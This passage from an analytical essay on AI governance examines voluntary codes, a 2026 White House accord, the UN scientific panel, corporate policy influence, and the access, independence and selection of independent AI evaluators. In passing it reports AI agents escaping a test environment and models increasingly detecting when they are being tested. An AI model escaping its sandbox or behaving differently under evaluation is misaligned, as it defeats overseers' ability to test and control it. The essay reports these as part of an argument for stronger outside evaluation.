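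Developers had additional power because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A children's charity has no such power, because the code places no duties on it. Drafters who want a voluntary code to succeed therefore have to worry more about losing the companies than about losing anyone else.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 gave companies even more power, because no law backed it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text with President Trump. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

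No union, civil society group or evaluator signed. Each company could have declined, so it effectively had a veto over its own duties, and the public was at best on the third rung. In *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership*, an opinion piece from after the midterm elections, Roark accuses the Trump administration of having handed technology executives "the pen to write the rules". Roark offers no evidence of who drafted what, but the accusation is close to accurate for a set of voluntary promises.

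The accord includes outside testing, which evaluators had long wanted, but probably not because they wanted it. Earlier that month, the heads of frontier companies had also called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer. The accord didn't specify how the reviews should work, which evaluators care about most. Two weeks later, around 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

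### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and another body to discuss it. All 193 member states agreed to set up the panel. The secretary-general picked a shortlist for its 40 seats, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Governments therefore had a vote on the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity.

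The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that governments could influence such a report in ways that outsiders can't see. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and it is unclear whether the AI panel will face anything similar. The AI panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence of capture.

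They also noticed that companies can be heard without having a seat on the panel. The panel warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. Part of what an official learns from the report is therefore what developers chose to measure. Disagreement within the panel is also hard to see, because the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point".

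Governments, scientists and civil society groups met in Geneva a week later for the Global Dialogue. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI, so at least one person from outside government had a leading role. She wrote that she hoped the meeting would turn the panel's evidence into a direction for policymakers and connect efforts such as the UK-funded report on AI safety and a planned one from the Global South. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Its co-chairs write a summary, and a contribution can appear in it without changing anyone's obligations.

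### How companies influence policy

A company can influence a rule long before anyone is invited to take part in writing it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy how this happens.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and not others | 15 |
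| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that pursue some aims at the expense of others. Their answers help explain why counting seats at a meeting can mislead. Half the guests at Schumer's first forum came from outside the technology companies, but their presence didn't help with topics that never reached the agenda.

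Interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no written record, but they can't measure how well a channel works. If 15 experts mention agenda-setting and 13 mention lobbying, that doesn't mean agenda-setting has more effect. Seventeen people is also a small sample, and their views may partly come from the same articles and conversations.

Another method is to compare what a company asked for with the final text. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported in 2023 that the version of the AI Act then before the European Parliament did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had wanted it too, and some legislators may have agreed with them anyway. If a company requests 20 changes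 and drafters make 12 that they had already planned, the comparison gives a success rate of 60% even though the requests had no effect.

Comparing many rules and many commenters reduces this problem. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined comments on 30 rules from four US agencies. It found that the agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, especially when most commenters were businesses, and changed them much less for other commenters. None of the rules was about AI, and businesses may have sent better-informed comments. Still, the same approach would suit the EU code, which has three public drafts and a final version to compare.

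### When consultation changes nothing

Arnstein was especially critical of consultation that changes nothing. Residents could say they had "participated in participation", and officials could prove they had gone through the required motions. On this view, an empty consultation is worse than none because it makes a decision officials have already made look as if the public had approved it.

Authors, musicians and publishers raised a similar complaint about the EU code. In July 2025 a broad coalition of their organisations declared that they had engaged in good faith and in great detail, but that the outcome failed to address their main concerns. Publishers and AI developers wanted opposite things on copyright, so the drafters had to disappoint at least one of them, and the coalition's loss does not prove that nobody listened. Better evidence would be whether the question was still open when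 the organisers asked it, and whether they explained why they rejected the answers. The rules on discrimination moved back and forth between drafts, so at least some of the code was open.

An organisation that distrusts a process has to decide whether to join it. Let *p* be the chance that its presence improves the text, *G* the value of that improvement, and *C* the harm it does by making a bad text look respectable. Joining is worthwhile if

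*p* × *G* > *C*

A small charity with a 5% chance of winning a change worth 100 can expect a gain of 5. If its name adds little prestige to the result, so that *C*, the harm done by lending its name, is 2, it should take part. A famous union federation might do harm worth 10 by lending its name, so it would need at least a 10% chance of winning the same change. Either group can reduce *C* by announcing at the start that attendance is not endorsement and by publishing what it asked for, which also lets outsiders compare its requests with the text.

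### Closed doors and open hearings

Small groups can agree faster because they contain fewer pairs of people who might disagree. Six signatories form 15 pairs, while a thousand participants form almost half a million. The EU code came out more than two months after its legal deadline. The White House accord fitted on a page, partly because it left the hardest questions for later.

Some information is dangerous to publish. If a developer publishes exactly how its agents escaped from a test environment, someone may use the details to attack another company. People are also often more candid in private. A chief executive may privately admit to senators that her company does not understand its latest model, but she is unlikely to tell her shareholders. American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash meetings relied on privacy for much the same reason.

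However, people can use a private meeting to ask for favours as well as to make candid admissions, and other experts can't correct false claims made there. Hickok and Rotenberg offer a useful comparison in the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, where Rotenberg testified. The commission held public hearings even though it dealt with national security, and it questioned President Bush in private. A public inquiry can therefore hear some of its evidence behind closed doors. The organisers of a closed meeting can still publish the guest list, the guests' written submissions, and a reply to the main arguments.

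Hickok and Rotenberg renewed their demand on 30 November 2026, after Democrats won control of the Senate in the midterm elections. They want the next majority leader to promise public hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, teachers, parents, civil rights advocates, independent scientists and people affected by AI systems. They also want a timetable for legislation. A week earlier, Senator John Hickenlooper said that the new leader should have a "day one plan for responsible regulation".

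The public cares more about AI than it did in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures (Roark counts 40 of 41, in ten states). These votes are strong evidence that people want a say in where companies build data centres, but much weaker evidence of what they think about rules for testing frontier models.

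The two writers overstate their case when they blame closed meetings for the lack of legislation. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Other Senate committees held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one where Altman testified, and those did not lead to a comprehensive law either. The better argument for open hearings is that the public could see what companies tell senators and check it later. A public hearing is still only consultation on Arnstein's ladder, so the two writers are asking for very little.

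### Evaluators as a separate kind of participant

Independent evaluators test AI models or check a company's safety practices from outside. They are useful if they can find out what a company would prefer to hide and tell people. To do this they need access to the model, and with it they can change what a committee's members believe without having a seat themselves. They don't fit on the ladder, because they need no vote over the rules and nobody expects them to resemble the public.

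On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public statement on how embedding evaluators should work. The evaluation nonprofit Transluce founded the network and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The evaluators have an interest in the idea, since companies that adopt it may hire them. But the signatories also include Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who have less to gain and disagree on many other questions about AI.

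The second statement on evaluation, *Trust Needs Evidence*, followed in October and is the think tanks' letter in Pielemeier's comparison. Drafted at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, it calls for shared standards to make results comparable between countries. A model that passes an easy test in one country may fail a hard one in another, so a government can't use a foreign result unless it knows which test the evaluator ran. The evaluators' network also wants its conditions standardised, codified and enforced.

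The first statement is more specific about access, independence and publication. The table compares three of its conditions with what companies had offered by October 2026.

| | What the evaluators' statement asks for | What companies have offered |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems, data and offices as senior staff doing similar work, and one-to-one talks with employees | "Employee-like" access in principle, with details still open at Anthropic |
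| Independence | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on the findings | Anthropic chose Faculty, part of Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses |
| Publication | Evaluators control their reports, and companies may remove only certain sensitive information for a limited time | Anthropic gives this control to evaluators it already knows but keeps a right of approval over new ones. OpenAI removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major cuts |

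Two further conditions are that each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and that evaluators are safe from retaliation. They would need protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. No company appears to have promised that.

### What the companies have granted

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened towards some evaluators.

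Like the drug companies that feared inspectors, AI developers legitimately worry that an evaluator could take their trade secrets to a rival. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may be reluctant to speak frankly about a risk while a colleague is listening. The ban would also make an evaluator more dependent on one company's goodwill.

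The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what access can mean in practice. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. The researchers said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also disclosed that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

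Independent evaluators often have little time as well. The nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test the biological capabilities of the Astra model before its release, but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. The network's standard, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days, according to NPR. A shorter test can still find a danger, but if it finds none, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a longer test.

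Even evaluators with plenty of time would face scientific limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. Apollo, which itself evaluates models, warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

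### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The harshest criticism of the evaluators concerns their ties to the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a small group of organisations that share board members, donors and former colleagues. He mentions Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before co-founding Guidelight, one of the nonprofits behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Bak-Coleman scorns people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, which may make him less charitable to organisations that work on that danger. But some evaluators confirm part of what he describes. METR disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that its access to non-public models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Apart from this access, it takes no payment from them.

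Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry. Excluding them all would leave few people who know how to do the tests. Disclosure rules are a reasonable compromise, but Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in those the network adopted in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that they miss recent employment and pending job offers, and can't address cases where an evaluator hopes to be invited to the next evaluation.

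That last problem is the most serious because it can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, and that when a model has a dangerous flaw, a strict evaluator finds it 80% of the time and a lenient one 40% of the time. If companies invite back only those who found nothing, 20% of the strict evaluators and 60% of the lenient ones return, so three quarters of those who return are lenient. Disclosure would not reveal anything wrong, because nobody has lied or taken a bribe.

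Companies could avoid this by letting someone else choose their assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund under an independent nonprofit, with input from industry and civil society and clear criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. The fund would address the question of money, but companies could still refuse access to assessors they disliked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 right-to-warn statement, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty to accept outside evaluations would change this.

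No such law exists yet, NPR reports, and the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But developers still choose their own evaluators, and signing the code is voluntary.
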